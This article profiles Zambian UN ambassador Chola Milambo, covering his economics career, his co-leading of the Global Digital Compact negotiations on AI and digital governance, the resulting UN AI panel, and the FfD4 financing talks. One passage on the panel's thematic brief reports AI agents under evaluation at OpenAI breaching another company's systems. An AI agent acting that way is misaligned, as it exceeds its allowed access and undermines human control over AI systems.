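# Chola Milambo: career, United Nations roles and work on AI governance

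## From economist to Zambia's ambassador at the United Nations

Chola Milambo, a Zambian economist, has been his country's Permanent Representative to the United Nations in New York since May 2022. He previously worked in central banking, taxation and development finance. People who follow artificial intelligence know him mainly because he and Sweden's ambassador led the negotiation of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation and AI. Zambia's Permanent Mission to the UN, in its website biography of Milambo, calls the Compact the first global framework for digital cooperation and AI governance.

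### What a permanent representative does

A permanent representative is the ambassador who heads a country's mission to the United Nations. Unlike an ambassador in a foreign capital, who deals mainly with one government, a permanent representative deals with all the other member states. The *Diplomatic Staff* page of the Permanent Mission of Zambia to the United Nations gives Milambo's full title as "Ambassador Extraordinary and Plenipotentiary", the traditional title for an envoy of the highest rank with full power to represent the state. The government at home decides how the country votes and what it can accept, and the ambassador advises it, reports back, and speaks and negotiates within those limits. A minister speaks on the largest occasions. According to the mission, Foreign Minister Mulambo Haimbe gave Zambia's speech on 26 September 2026 in the General Debate, the annual round of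 addresses by leaders and ministers.

Much of a permanent representative's work takes place in the UN General Assembly, where Zambia has one vote, like every other member state. Most Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, so their influence depends on how many states support them, and diplomats work hard to agree on a text before the vote. The Assembly does its detailed work in six main committees, on subjects that range from disarmament to international law. Zambia's mission lists ten staff besides the ambassador. Each committee has one staff member assigned to it, with the military adviser covering disarmament, and one officer, Moses Jere, handles digital matters. The ambassador's own expertise probably matters more in a mission this small than it would in a large one.

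Milambo follows instructions from Lusaka when he represents Zambia. When he serves as a co-facilitator, his job is instead to draft a text and lead all the member states to agreement on it, usually with one other appointed ambassador. A sentence in such a text is therefore poor evidence of what Zambia wanted, and even poorer evidence of what Milambo thinks.

Milambo formally took up his post as Zambia's ambassador to the United Nations on 17 May 2022, when he presented his credentials to Secretary-General António Guterres. Credentials are a letter of appointment, signed by the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister, which establishes that the ambassador speaks for the government. The two main public sources on Milambo's earlier career are the UN's one-page biographical note from that day, *New Permanent Representative of Zambia Presents Credentials* (2022), and the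 biography on his mission's website.

### Education and work in Zambia

Milambo has a bachelor's degree in economics from the University of Zambia, a master's from the University of Nairobi in Kenya and a doctorate from Howard University in Washington, D.C. He is a Fulbright Scholar, under the US government's international exchange program. Neither biography gives the years of his degrees. The United Nations credited him with "nearly three decades" of experience in 2022, and his mission credited him with more than three in its 2026 biography, so he must have started work between about 1992 and 1996.

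In Zambia he worked at the Bank of Zambia, the country's central bank, at the Zambia Revenue Authority, and in the Department of Taxes at the Ministry of Finance. The mission's biography leaves out the ministry, describes his positions at the central bank and the revenue authority as senior, and adds that he taught economics at the University of Zambia and at Howard. The UN note lists the ministry but doesn't mention the teaching. The accounts are consistent, but without dates or job titles they don't establish the order in which he held these posts, or whether he taught at Howard as a doctoral student or afterwards.

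### At the World Bank in Washington

He then worked in Washington for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that cannot meet their foreign payments, and for the World Bank Group, which finances development. The biographies do not list his IMF title. His most prominent post at the World Bank was Senior Adviser to the Executive Director for Africa Group 1.

The World Bank belongs to its member governments, and a board of executive directors in Washington approves its loans and policies on their behalf. The largest shareholders have a director each, while most other countries share one. Africa Group 1 is a constituency of 22 countries that share a director. Most are in eastern and southern Africa, from Sudan and Somalia down to Namibia and Eswatini, but The Gambia, Liberia and Sierra Leone are in the west. Its executive director and advisers work inside the Bank but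 answer to these governments.

According to the United Nations, Milambo was lead adviser for three of the 22 countries: Botswana, Ethiopia and Zambia. This division of labour makes sense given the size of the office. In *Annual Report 2018*, a presentation to the constituency's finance ministers and other governors, the then executive director counted 11 advisers and senior advisers (Bvumbe, 2018). They came from 11 countries, including Zambia but not Botswana or Ethiopia. Advisers therefore had to learn the business of other governments and argue for them.

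He also had to do it with little voting power. Votes at the World Bank depend largely on shareholdings, and Bvumbe reported that the constituency's share had slipped from 2.03 to 1.93 percent by March 2018. The same 22 countries cast more than a tenth of the votes in the General Assembly. They could not carry a decision at the Bank by themselves, so the office had to rely on persuasion, alliances with other directors and knowledge of the files.

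The World Bank's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) for Africa Group 1 describes that work in detail. The office was pressing for Eritrea, Somalia, Sudan and Zimbabwe to resume normal relations with the Bank. Arrears on old debts were a large part of the difficulty, and the Bank provided Somalia with up to $205 million in exceptional grants while it worked towards debt relief. Anne Kabagambe, the executive director who followed Bvumbe, visited ten of the member states in a year. In Ethiopia she discussed the privatisation and reform of state-owned companies with the finance minister and the central bank governor. A lead adviser on the country would be expected to prepare for such a meeting. The office also received visiting presidents and followed the negotiations over new money for the poorest countries. Its advisers had to keep up with the Bank's projects in all 22 countries and with the departments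 responsible for particular sectors. By 2019 the agenda included debt and technology, and Milambo later negotiated on both in New York.

He had probably left by then. The World Bank recorded that a new senior adviser from Ethiopia joined the office on 1 August 2019, replacing "the senior advisor from Zambia". The report gives no name at that point, but the title matches Milambo's, and only one of the 11 advisers the previous October had come from Zambia. If he was that adviser, he became ambassador more than two and a half years after leaving. His mission's biography also lists him as a Board Operations Officer, a post he may have held during that period or earlier.

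### The Livingstone meeting

One item in the UN note needs correcting. Milambo also served as technical adviser to the executive director on the International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank Group that gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries. The United Nations says he was "instrumental" in that role in strengthening relations with Zambia, including by helping the country be selected to host IDA's "eighteenth replenishment" in November 2018.

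In November 2018 Zambia hosted the mid-term review of IDA's eighteenth replenishment, a meeting at which donors and borrowers check how the money is being used and adjust the plan. A replenishment is the round of negotiations, normally held every three years, in which donor governments pledge new money to IDA. The eighteenth had ended well before the meeting, and Bvumbe reported in October 2018 that IDA had already committed $24 billion of the resulting $75 billion. In April, when the Bank announced the choice of Livingstone, QFM Zambia's *Zambia to host World Bank's IDA meeting in November* (2018) had correctly described the meeting as a mid-term review. The International Development Association's *IDA18 Mid-Term Review* page gives the dates as 13 and 14 November.

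As a result of the review, the Bank's board moved $2 billion between IDA's funding programmes in January 2019, including an exceptional $400 million for Yemen. The Livingstone meeting was also due to open discussion of the next replenishment. But the credit the UN note gives Milambo concerns relations with Zambia and the choice of host, and is not evidence that he negotiated a $75 billion pledge round.

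### A diplomat from outside the foreign ministry

Neither published biography of Milambo lists any post in Zambia's foreign ministry, or any ambassadorship, before 2022. UN notes of this kind normally mention such posts, which suggests he held none. The equivalent note on his predecessor, Ngosa Simbyakula, begins with his time as ambassador to the United States, followed by his years as minister for home affairs and then for justice. Lazarous Kapambwe, an earlier permanent representative, was a long-serving diplomat. When he returned to New York, the United Nations recorded that he had been ambassador to Ethiopia and had already served one term as permanent representative, from 2007 to 2012.

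Milambo thus came to diplomacy from economics and from abroad, but the contrast with his predecessors is limited. An adviser to an executive director also speaks for governments, within limits that they set, to people who represent other governments. Zambia's mission had also done economic work for the whole UN membership before Milambo arrived. During his first term, Kapambwe co-chaired a UN working group on the world financial crisis and presided over the Economic and Social Council, the UN's main body for economic and social questions.

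### Appointment and first aims

President Hakainde Hichilema swore Milambo in in Lusaka on 30 March 2022, seven weeks before Milambo presented his credentials in New York. Milambo was living in the United States at the time. According to Lusaka Times' *Be a Team Player, HH tells newly appointed Zambia's Permanent Resident* (HH is the president's nickname), Hichilema spoke mostly about war and instability, which he said were taking time and resources away from economies. He told Milambo to be a team player, to work with other countries on strategies for economic development, and to put the people of Zambia before personal interests.

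Milambo thanked the president for his confidence in Zambian talent in the diaspora. He described his task as economic diplomacy, the use of foreign relations to bring in trade, investment and finance. His approach rested on "three Ps" of people, partnerships and peace, which he said would together deliver a fourth, prosperity. The speech was ceremonial, and he did not set out a programme. The remarks printed by the Lusaka Times did not mention digital technology, and the Global Digital Compact was still more than two years away.

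Choosing an economist made sense given Zambia's finances at the time. The country had defaulted on its foreign bonds in November 2020 and was still negotiating with its creditors when Milambo took up the post. According to the IMF, it reached terms with its official creditors, meaning other governments, in June 2023. It later completed an exchange of its bonds, but the IMF still considered it at high risk of debt distress. Hichilema did not cite the debt as his reason in the remarks the newspaper reported. But Milambo had worked at both the IMF and the World Bank, so could speak about debt and development finance from experience, and in 2025 helped negotiate the outcome of FfD4, a UN conference on that subject in Seville.

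### Still in office in 2026

Voters re-elected President Hichilema, who had appointed Milambo, on 13 August 2026, and he began his second term on 1 September, according to the Permanent Mission of Zambia to the United Nations. Economic diplomacy remains his policy. Kunda (2026) reported in *Diplomacy Vital* that the president planned to use it over the next five years to attract investment, deepen trade and strengthen international partnerships.

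Milambo was still permanent representative in September 2026, when the mission gave him that title in *United Nations (UN) General Assembly Adopts "Correct the Map" Resolution*, a statement dated 10 September. The resolution, which Togo led and Zambia voted for, encourages governments and schools to replace the Mercator map, on which Africa looks about the size of Greenland, with one that shows the continents at their true relative size. Milambo welcomed the vote as a historic moment for Africa. Later that month, his signed welcome message was still on the mission's home page, next to the news of Haimbe's speech to the General Assembly.

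## Leading the negotiation of the Global Digital Compact

Milambo and Sweden's ambassador led the negotiation of the Global Digital Compact for almost a year before world leaders adopted it in New York on 22 September 2024. The compact covers the internet and data as well as AI. It is an annex to the Pact for the Future, the main agreement of that month's UN Summit of the Future.

### What a co-facilitator controls

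The President of the General Assembly appoints co-facilitators by letter. In December 2023, the then president, Francis (2023), wrote to all missions to confirm that on 10 October he had appointed Milambo and Anna Karin Eneström, Sweden's permanent representative, to lead the talks.

The appointment put the two ambassadors in charge of the text and the calendar. They decided which proposals went into each draft, looked for compromise wording, and judged when a version was ready for states to approve. The role carried no vote, and the member states made the final decision.

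Zambia belongs to the Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates jointly at the UN. The G77 criticised parts of Milambo's first draft in April 2024 and objected to his third revision in July. He was therefore defending texts that his own country's bloc wanted to change, which is another reason not to read the Compact as a record of his opinions.

### Taking over from Rwanda

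According to the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page on the negotiation, the permanent representatives of Rwanda and Sweden were appointed to lead it in October 2022. They held consultations in the first half of 2023, including eight thematic sessions, one of which covered AI and other emerging technologies. Zambia, represented by Milambo, then took Rwanda's place. Neither that page nor Francis's letter explains why Rwanda left or why Zambia replaced it. The change kept an African country alongside a European one, but that does not explain why Zambia was chosen over other African countries.

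Milambo therefore missed the exploratory phase, while Eneström worked on both that phase and the drafting. But no draft of the Compact existed when Milambo arrived, so he took part in writing it from the first version.

### Consultations and the zero draft

The co-facilitators issued their roadmap on 15 December 2023 and held two rounds of consultations in February and early March. Governments and stakeholders (companies, civil society groups, academics and internet engineers) had separate sessions. In *Statement by co-facilitator of Global Digital Compact*, Eneström (2024) told a working group of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, that governments and stakeholders should listen to each other during this phase, but that only member states would negotiate. By mid-April, Eneström and Milambo (2024) had counted more than 550 written submissions on behalf of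 over 6,000 entities.

Francis (2024) sent the zero draft, the first full text, to all missions on 1 April, and the co-facilitators presented it four days later. The machine transcript in Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024) shows that Milambo introduced the part on AI. Speaking for both co-facilitators, he called the Compact a chance to lay foundations for international AI governance. He said the proposals drew on an earlier General Assembly resolution, on submissions, and on the work of the High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group advising the UN. The proposed scientific panel built on that group's work, as Eneström later acknowledged, so it would be wrong to credit the idea to Milambo.

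Uganda, replying for the G77, called the AI proposals "a good basis" but wanted a leading role for the UN, more help for developing countries, and attention to the effect of AI on jobs. It also asked for more time before the first reading, the section-by-section discussion planned for 12 April. The G77 objected most sharply to the draft's description of technology transfer as "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms", calling these qualifiers excessive and unacceptable. By July the word "voluntary" had been removed from those passages, but "mutually agreed terms" remained.

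Other delegations asked what a proposed global fund for AI would add and what it would cost. Several worried that new UN bodies would duplicate existing ones.

### Travel and revisions

The co-facilitators also took the draft to Beijing in April, where they discussed AI governance, internet access and network security, according to the Zambia Mission's *Global Digital Compact Co-facilitators visited China in April 2024*. On 8 May they met African data experts in Addis Ababa and also discussed the African Union's own digital compact, according to the Mission's *Global Digital Compact Co-facilitators attend Data Deep-Dive in Addis Ababa*. The visits gave them a view of the positions behind the statements made in New York, but neither account reports that the draft changed as a result.

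The first revision, released on 15 May, changed the title of the AI objective. The zero draft had proposed to "govern" emerging technologies, including AI, while the revision proposed to "enhance international governance" of them, according to Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available*. States discussed this version section by section on 6 and 7 June. In a letter of 3 June, Eneström and Milambo had planned to present the second revision on 20 June and reach consensus before a UN development forum in July. The United Nations' second revision (2024) is dated 26 June, six days later than planned.

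On 12 July they put a third revision under a silence procedure, with a deadline of 3 p.m. on 16 July. Under this procedure, a draft passes without a meeting unless a state objects, or "breaks silence", by the deadline. The Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* traces the General Assembly's use of the method to the Covid-19 pandemic.

The procedure failed. In *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, Surasky (2024) lists the European Union, the G77, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand among those that objected. He writes that the disputes were over internet governance, AI governance and how commitments would be monitored, and he thought starting the procedure was unwise. The breadth of the objections supports him, since the rich countries and the main bloc of developing countries both refused the text.

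The co-facilitators met stakeholders again on 22 August and put a fourth revision under the silence procedure on 27 August. More objections to the Summit texts followed, and on 19 September Eneström said the Pact and its annex were still not agreed.

At the opening of the Summit, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact which said that the UN must not intervene in matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* reports that the Republic of the Congo responded with a motion to take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and the Assembly then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote. The amendment did not concern AI, but the Compact would have failed if the Pact had.

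### What happened to the AI provisions

The main AI provisions changed as follows from the United Nations' zero draft of the *Global Digital Compact* (2024) to *GDC Rev 3* (2024) and the adopted *Global Digital Compact*. "AI capacity-building" means helping countries gain the skills, data, computing power and institutions they need to use and govern AI.

| Provision | Zero draft, 1 April | Third revision, 11 July | Adopted text, 22 September |
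|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Panel on AI | Reports every six months, with early warnings if necessary | Assessments of impacts, risks and opportunities, with no schedule | As in July, with "Independent" now part of the name |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Annual, with experts from business, civil society, academia and government AI safety institutes | No set frequency; open to governments and all relevant stakeholders; could use the panel's work | As in July, but without the link to the panel |
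| AI capacity-building | A commitment to do more, including training, computing power and shared data | Encouragement of partnerships, including access to open models, open data and computing power | Almost unchanged from July |
| Funding for it | A Global Fund with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025 | An invitation to the Secretary-General to develop financing options | A request for voluntary options that take account of proposals for a Global Fund |

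The deepest cuts came before states broke the silence procedure. Surasky's comparison shows that the second revision, of 26 June, still contained an annual dialogue and a Global Fund, but both were gone by 11 July. After the objections, the paragraphs on the panel and the dialogue barely changed, even though several of the largest participants had asked to reopen them. By July, Milambo and Eneström had probably found most of the available agreement on AI by accepting less precise wording.

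The funding clause was an exception and became stronger again. The adopted text replaces an invitation with a request and again mentions the Global Fund by name, though only as a proposal to take into account. Alison Gillwald of the think tank Research ICT Africa told TechCentral that South Africa was among the countries that held out for a solidarity fund for AI. There is no public record of which governments blocked the fund. The adopted text does not call on governments and companies to contribute to a global AI fund, although Euronews (2024) reported that it did.

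Developing countries gained some language elsewhere. The final text calls for "full and equal representation" of all countries in AI governance and for efforts to address harm to employment, both of which the G77 had requested in April. It also includes a promise of "robust human oversight" of AI systems, a phrase absent from the zero draft. But the text moved away from the G77's largest institutional demand. The zero draft recognised a "central" role for the UN in supporting AI governance, while the adopted version recognises an "important" one.

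### How the co-facilitators judged the result

Three days before the adoption, an audience member at a Carnegie Council event in New York said he had seen fundamental language disappear from successive drafts, and asked Milambo and Eneström what had been lost in the negotiations. Milambo replied that they had started with a very ambitious text and that ambition "did come down a bit". He named one loss, a dashboard for tracking progress against the targets, but stressed that the high-level review and a progress report remained.

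The "dashboard" he mentioned was probably the interactive portal in the zero draft, through which governments would have reported each year on what they had done. No draft provision is called a dashboard. Eneström added that they had wanted concrete, measurable commitments and had to drop some. For example, the goal that 80 percent of people should have basic digital skills became "maximum coverage" for as many as possible.

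Their account is accurate but generous. The zero draft had proposed a review every two years, starting in the General Assembly's 2025–26 session, but the adopted text provides for a single review meeting, in the session that begins in September 2027. In his answer, Milambo also left out the Global Fund, arguably the biggest loss for countries like Zambia. He was speaking while the text was still being negotiated, and he had good reason not to draw attention to what was missing while trying to secure a deal.

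### Criticism of the Compact and the replies

The most persistent complaint concerned human rights. ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) raised it days after states broke silence in July, and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, concluded that the text had become vaguer on rights with successive revisions. On internet shutdowns, for example, the zero draft required any restriction on access to meet the principles of legality, necessity, proportionality and non-discrimination. DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4*, an analysis by an internet research group, found that the August version instead required compliance with national legislation and international law. This weakened the text, because governments write their own national legislation.

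Scott Campbell of the UN human rights office was more hopeful. At the Carnegie Council event, he argued that the Compact still refers to human rights and that states already have an accepted body of human rights law to apply. His argument is stronger for AI than for internet access, because the adopted AI section still commits governments to act "in full respect of international law, including international human rights law".

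Critics also objected to how the talks ended. The co-facilitators published the zero draft and the first two revisions but not the third, which Surasky knew from a leak. DNSRF described the August session with stakeholders as a series of two-minute statements with little debate. The fourth revision went to states only five days later. The Manushya Foundation (2024), an Asian human rights group, accused the negotiators of shaping the Compact behind closed doors.

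Milambo called the process difficult but "inclusive and transparent". Eneström pointed to open sessions with 500 to 700 participants, but these took place in 2023, before Milambo's appointment, so they do not rebut a complaint about July and August 2024. A better defence is that Eneström had said in February that only states would negotiate, as is normal for an agreement among governments. DNSRF itself thought that internet groups could accept the changes it examined.

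Felix Mutati, Zambia's minister of technology and science, also received praise for "successfully negotiating" the Compact, according to Ranjan (2024) in *Zambia Co-Facilitates Global Digital Compact with Sweden at UN General Assembly*. The same article says that Zambia did the work through Milambo. Mutati represented the government that backed the effort, and spoke about the Compact at a Summit roundtable with Google's chief executive. The appointment letter and the co-facilitators' correspondence name only the two ambassadors, Milambo and Eneström.

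### From the Compact to a working panel

In August 2024 Surasky feared that the Compact would end up as a document of good wishes. On AI, that fear has proved partly unfounded. The adopted text left the design of the panel and the dialogue to a second negotiation, led by the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists a first consultation in January 2025, a zero draft in March and a fifth reading in May. The General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025.

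The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) restored some of the details dropped during Milambo's negotiation. The panel must publish a report every year, rather than every six months as the zero draft had proposed, and may add shorter thematic briefs. The dialogue is annual again, and the panel presents its report there. Neither covers military uses of AI. The resolution created no fund for AI capacity-building and relies on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions to support the two bodies.

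The panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join. Members must disclose conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The current co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel first met on 3 March 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

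The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes findings in seven areas, including the economy, security and child safety. It also describes a dilemma for governments, because by the time the evidence on a risk is clear, it may be too late to act. The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) cites the report's estimate that the complexity of tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. In September the panel announced its first thematic brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief covers an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The panel warned that stopping the incident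 did not guarantee that humans can reliably control AI agents.

The panel has already attracted criticism. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argued that its definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the systems. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The second criticism could be more damaging, because governments are unlikely to rely on the panel's assessments if they doubt its independence.

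The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with about 1,500 delegates expected. *First Global Dialogue on AI Governance Held in Geneva* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, lists its four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, capacity-building, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight. The panel presented its report. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) records calls to move from abstract ethics to implementation, but the meeting had no mandate to agree rules. The resolution asked only for a summary by the meeting's co-chairs.

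The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, according to *International Community Calls for an Inclusive AI Governance System* (Wang and Chen, 2026). Its co-chairs have the harder task of leading governments to "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into the review of the Compact, where the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

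## Financing for development and other UN posts

Milambo was still negotiating the Global Digital Compact when he became one of four co-facilitators for the Fourth International Conference on Financing for Development (FfD4), a role he held from July 2024 to June 2025. In both roles he worked on a text for the whole UN membership. The conference, held in Seville from 30 June to 3 July 2025, dealt with how poorer countries pay for development through taxes, aid, trade, investment and borrowing. Earlier conferences in Monterrey (2002), Doha (2008) and Addis Ababa (2015) each produced an agreement on the subject.

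### Election in Addis Ababa

This time a preparatory committee open to all member states chose the co-facilitators, rather than the President of the General Assembly. At its first session, in Addis Ababa from 22 to 26 July 2024, delegates elected Milambo, Merete Fjeld Brattested of Norway, Lok Bahadur Thapa of Nepal and Alicia Buenrostro Massieu of Mexico, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 February 2025* (2025). Buenrostro Massieu was Mexico's deputy permanent representative, and the other three headed their countries' missions.

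The four came from four of the UN's five regional groups, so geography probably limited the choice of candidates. Still, the committee elected them by name, and it chose Milambo within ten days of the failure of the Compact's silence procedure. Other governments evidently still had confidence in him after that setback.

The co-facilitators shared the work. Thapa presented the zero draft to ambassadors in January 2025, and Milambo presented it to the preparatory committee on 10 February. Buenrostro Massieu explained the draft's proposals on debt and the IMF, and Brattested closed the discussion four days later. There is no basis for crediting any particular passage of the draft to Milambo.

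### The Lusaka retreat and the IMF meeting

In December 2024 Milambo, Brattested and colleagues (2024) promised governments a zero draft by 17 January and met that deadline. Milambo then hosted two meetings before the committee's February session.

From 26 to 28 January, experts and representatives of developing countries met in Lusaka to discuss the draft. Zambia Mission's *Global South Retreat on FFD4 Kicks Off in Lusaka* (2025) lists Project Starling, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation and the Southern African Institute for Policy Analysis and Research as co-sponsors. Milambo welcomed the participants, and Etambuyu Gundersen, a senior foreign ministry official, opened the event. The co-facilitators attended to hear the Global South's priorities. Participants also valued the retreat as a chance to coordinate among themselves.

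On 5 February Milambo and his colleagues brought IMF management to UN headquarters to meet the permanent representatives. The Zambia Mission (2025) reported that they discussed debt in low-income and emerging economies, and the "three-pillar approach" that the IMF and World Bank have adopted for countries struggling with debt payments. Milambo opened the session and acknowledged both the importance of the IMF's work to the success of FfD4 and the widespread calls to reform the international financial system.

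This meeting is the clearest documented link between FfD4 and his earlier career, since he had worked at both the IMF and the World Bank. The mission's account does not mention that work and attributes the meeting to the need for more dialogue between Washington and New York. His official biography, Zambia Mission's *H.E. Ambassador Chola Milambo, PhD*, lists FfD4 and his posts in Washington without connecting them. The sources show that he was again dealing with institutions and subjects he knew, but not that his background won him the role or shaped any of the text.

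### Disputes over debt, lending and the role of the UN

More than 200 participants worked through the zero draft in New York from 10 to 14 February. Many of their disagreements were about where governments should make decisions. Developing countries tended to want a larger role for the UN because they have far more voting weight in the General Assembly than at the IMF and World Bank, while rich countries tended to defend those two institutions.

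Debt was the hardest subject. Governments have no bankruptcy court, so a country that cannot pay its debts has to negotiate with other governments, banks and bondholders, through arrangements such as the Paris Club of creditor governments and the Common Framework of the G20, a group of large economies. The zero draft proposed a UN process to explore options for restructuring debt. The African Group, to which Zambia belongs, wanted a multilateral debt mechanism and a global debt authority. The United States opposed even the process, and Switzerland wanted the IMF, the World Bank and the G20 to review the system instead.

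The division was only partly between rich and poor countries. According to the Lowy Institute's *Seville compromise*, China, the largest bilateral lender to developing countries, joined the European Union and the United States in opposing a UN debt convention, and negotiators dropped it. India and Japan accepted a central register of sovereign debt, but India wanted the IMF to run it and Japan preferred the World Bank.

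Governments disagreed about how much development banks should lend. These banks, such as the World Bank, raise money on financial markets and lend it to poorer countries. The United States objected to a proposal to triple their lending capacity, according to the United Nations (2025). Developing countries also asked richer ones to pass on unused special drawing rights, a reserve asset that the IMF distributes mainly according to members' financial shares. Australia and Iceland opposed channelling these through the development banks, and Switzerland rejected a numerical target. The need for money from sources other than aid was growing. By late April, Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) noted that aid to vulnerable countries was expected to fall by 50 percent by the end of the year.

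The G77 also wanted to change how the IMF and World Bank are run. It asked to restore "basic votes", which every IMF member receives equally, to one ninth of the total. It also wanted to end the custom that a European heads the IMF and an American heads the World Bank. The European Union, Australia and Japan replied that only the IMF's own governing bodies should negotiate its governance.

AI was only a minor topic. The G77 and the European Union both opposed using the Compact's Global Dialogue on AI Governance to discuss the regulation of financial technology.

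### Agreement without the United States

The co-facilitators issued a revised draft on 10 March, according to IISD's *First Draft of FfD4 Outcome Available* (2025). They had planned to start line-by-line talks on 24 March, but Milambo and Brattested (2025) told governments the talks would run from 1 to 8 April instead. On 14 June the co-facilitators put a later version under the silence procedure, and states again objected. Milambo, Brattested and colleagues (2025) regretted this in a letter two days later and listed eight paragraphs they had changed in response, including 50f on the UN debt process.

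The preparatory committee met on 17 June to consider the result. In *Compromiso de Sevilla*, an analysis for Global Policy Forum Europe, Ellmers (2025) writes that states had objected to almost every paragraph and that consensus was in doubt until the last moment. The US delegate then announced that the United States was leaving the process and would not go to Seville. The remaining states approved the text by consensus, and the conference adopted it on its first day, 30 June. Ellmers credits the walkout with making consensus possible. The co-facilitators had kept the other governments together but had not found wording the United States would accept.

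The 38-page Compromiso de Sevilla (Seville Commitment) settled the main disputes as follows, according to Ellmers's digest:

- **Debt:** Governments will start a UN process to recommend ways of closing gaps in the debt system, including through a dialogue with the Paris Club and other creditors and debtors. A working group that includes the IMF and World Bank will propose voluntary principles for borrowing and lending. Borrowing countries get a platform where they can share experience and coordinate.
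- **Development lending:** The development banks' lending capacity should increase, "with the view to potentially tripling it". Countries that can afford to do so should voluntarily pass on at least half of their special drawing rights.
- **IMF governance:** The text invites the IMF's governors to consider increasing basic votes.

The UN thus gained a role in debt discussions but no power over creditors. The banks and the IMF continued to make the decisions on lending and votes.

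The General Assembly endorsed the text on 25 August 2025 in resolution 79/323. The UN General Assembly's *Sevilla Commitment* (2025) records 158 votes in favour, 2 against and 1 abstention. The United States had called for the vote. Its delegate objected to costly new bodies and to a UN role in debt, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *General Assembly*.

Several governments supported the document but dissociated themselves from parts of it. South Korea did so from paragraph 50f, and Belarus from a provision on registers of company ownership. Russia rejected the resolution's first paragraph, accusing Spain of obstructing its delegation, and opposed a central debt register. Down To Earth's *FFD4 Seville* also lists the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Canada and Japan among those that had distanced themselves in June from commitments on tax or debt. By August the United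 Kingdom had softened its position and said it wanted to play a constructive part in the debt process, while Switzerland regretted the process but supported the document as a whole.

The European Union dissociated itself from 50f and from a paragraph on climate. In *EU Statement* (2025), issued by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, it argued that a UN process would duplicate existing arrangements and could raise borrowing costs. It cited Zambia as evidence that those arrangements work, because restructuring agreements there and in Ghana covered almost 90 percent of the relevant creditors. But Zambia's experience also supports the case for a UN process, since the country needed more than two and a half years after its default to reach terms with its official creditors. The EU conceded that progress had been slow.

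### Whose text was it?

Zambia's delegation supported the resolution in the same debate and acknowledged that the text might not reflect every national or regional aspiration. It spoke "in its national capacity", not as a co-facilitator.

The mission had blurred this distinction in June. Zambia Mission's *UN Member States Approve the Outcome Document of the Fourth International Conference* (2025) called the mission a "penholder" and presented the work as part of Zambia's economic diplomacy, intended to amplify the voice of the Global South. It also announced approval by consensus without mentioning the US withdrawal. However, the result does not look like a text written for one bloc, since the African Group did not get the debt authority it wanted and the European Union failed to remove the UN process.

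Critics disagreed about the value of the compromise. *FfD4 Outcome Document* (2025), by the German development research institute IDOS, judged the outcome document insufficient but considered agreement among all countries except the United States an achievement. Mutazu's *Financing for Development (FfD) and Debt Mechanisms* (2026) argued that Seville had failed the Global South because it offered no credible solution to unsustainable debt. These judgments are compatible, since IDOS was crediting countries for reaching a deal in difficult conditions, while Mutazu was assessing the deal against what was needed.

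Campaigners also complained about access, as they had during the Compact negotiations. At the closing session in Seville, Flora Sonkin, speaking for the Civil Society Forum, said that governments had shut civil society groups out of the last rounds. According to the United Nations transcript, she added that the groups could not see the version of the draft showing which state had proposed what. The co-facilitators knew about the problem by February, when Brattested promised to look for a solution on participation.

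Zambia later offered to host the first Borrowers Forum, according to the Zambia Mission's *New York Mission Newsletter Edition 03 August 2025* (2025). Reform of voting power has moved more slowly. In April 2026, a speaker in the Bretton Woods Project's *Strained multilateralism* (2026) said governments still had not agreed on how to redistribute votes and had settled for smaller steps, such as training for board members from low-income countries.

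### Posts that went to Zambia or its region

Milambo's biography lists four other international posts. They are weaker evidence of his personal standing than his election in Addis Ababa, because countries or regional groups have a claim to most of them.

Milambo was a vice-president of the General Assembly in 2023–24 as the ambassador of Zambia, which held the office. The Assembly elects 21 vice-presidents each year and divides the places among regions, with six normally going to African states. Vice-presidents sit on the committee that recommends the agenda and can preside when the president is absent. The Zambia Mission reported that Zambia was elected by acclamation. Milambo's biography does not describe anything he did in the role.

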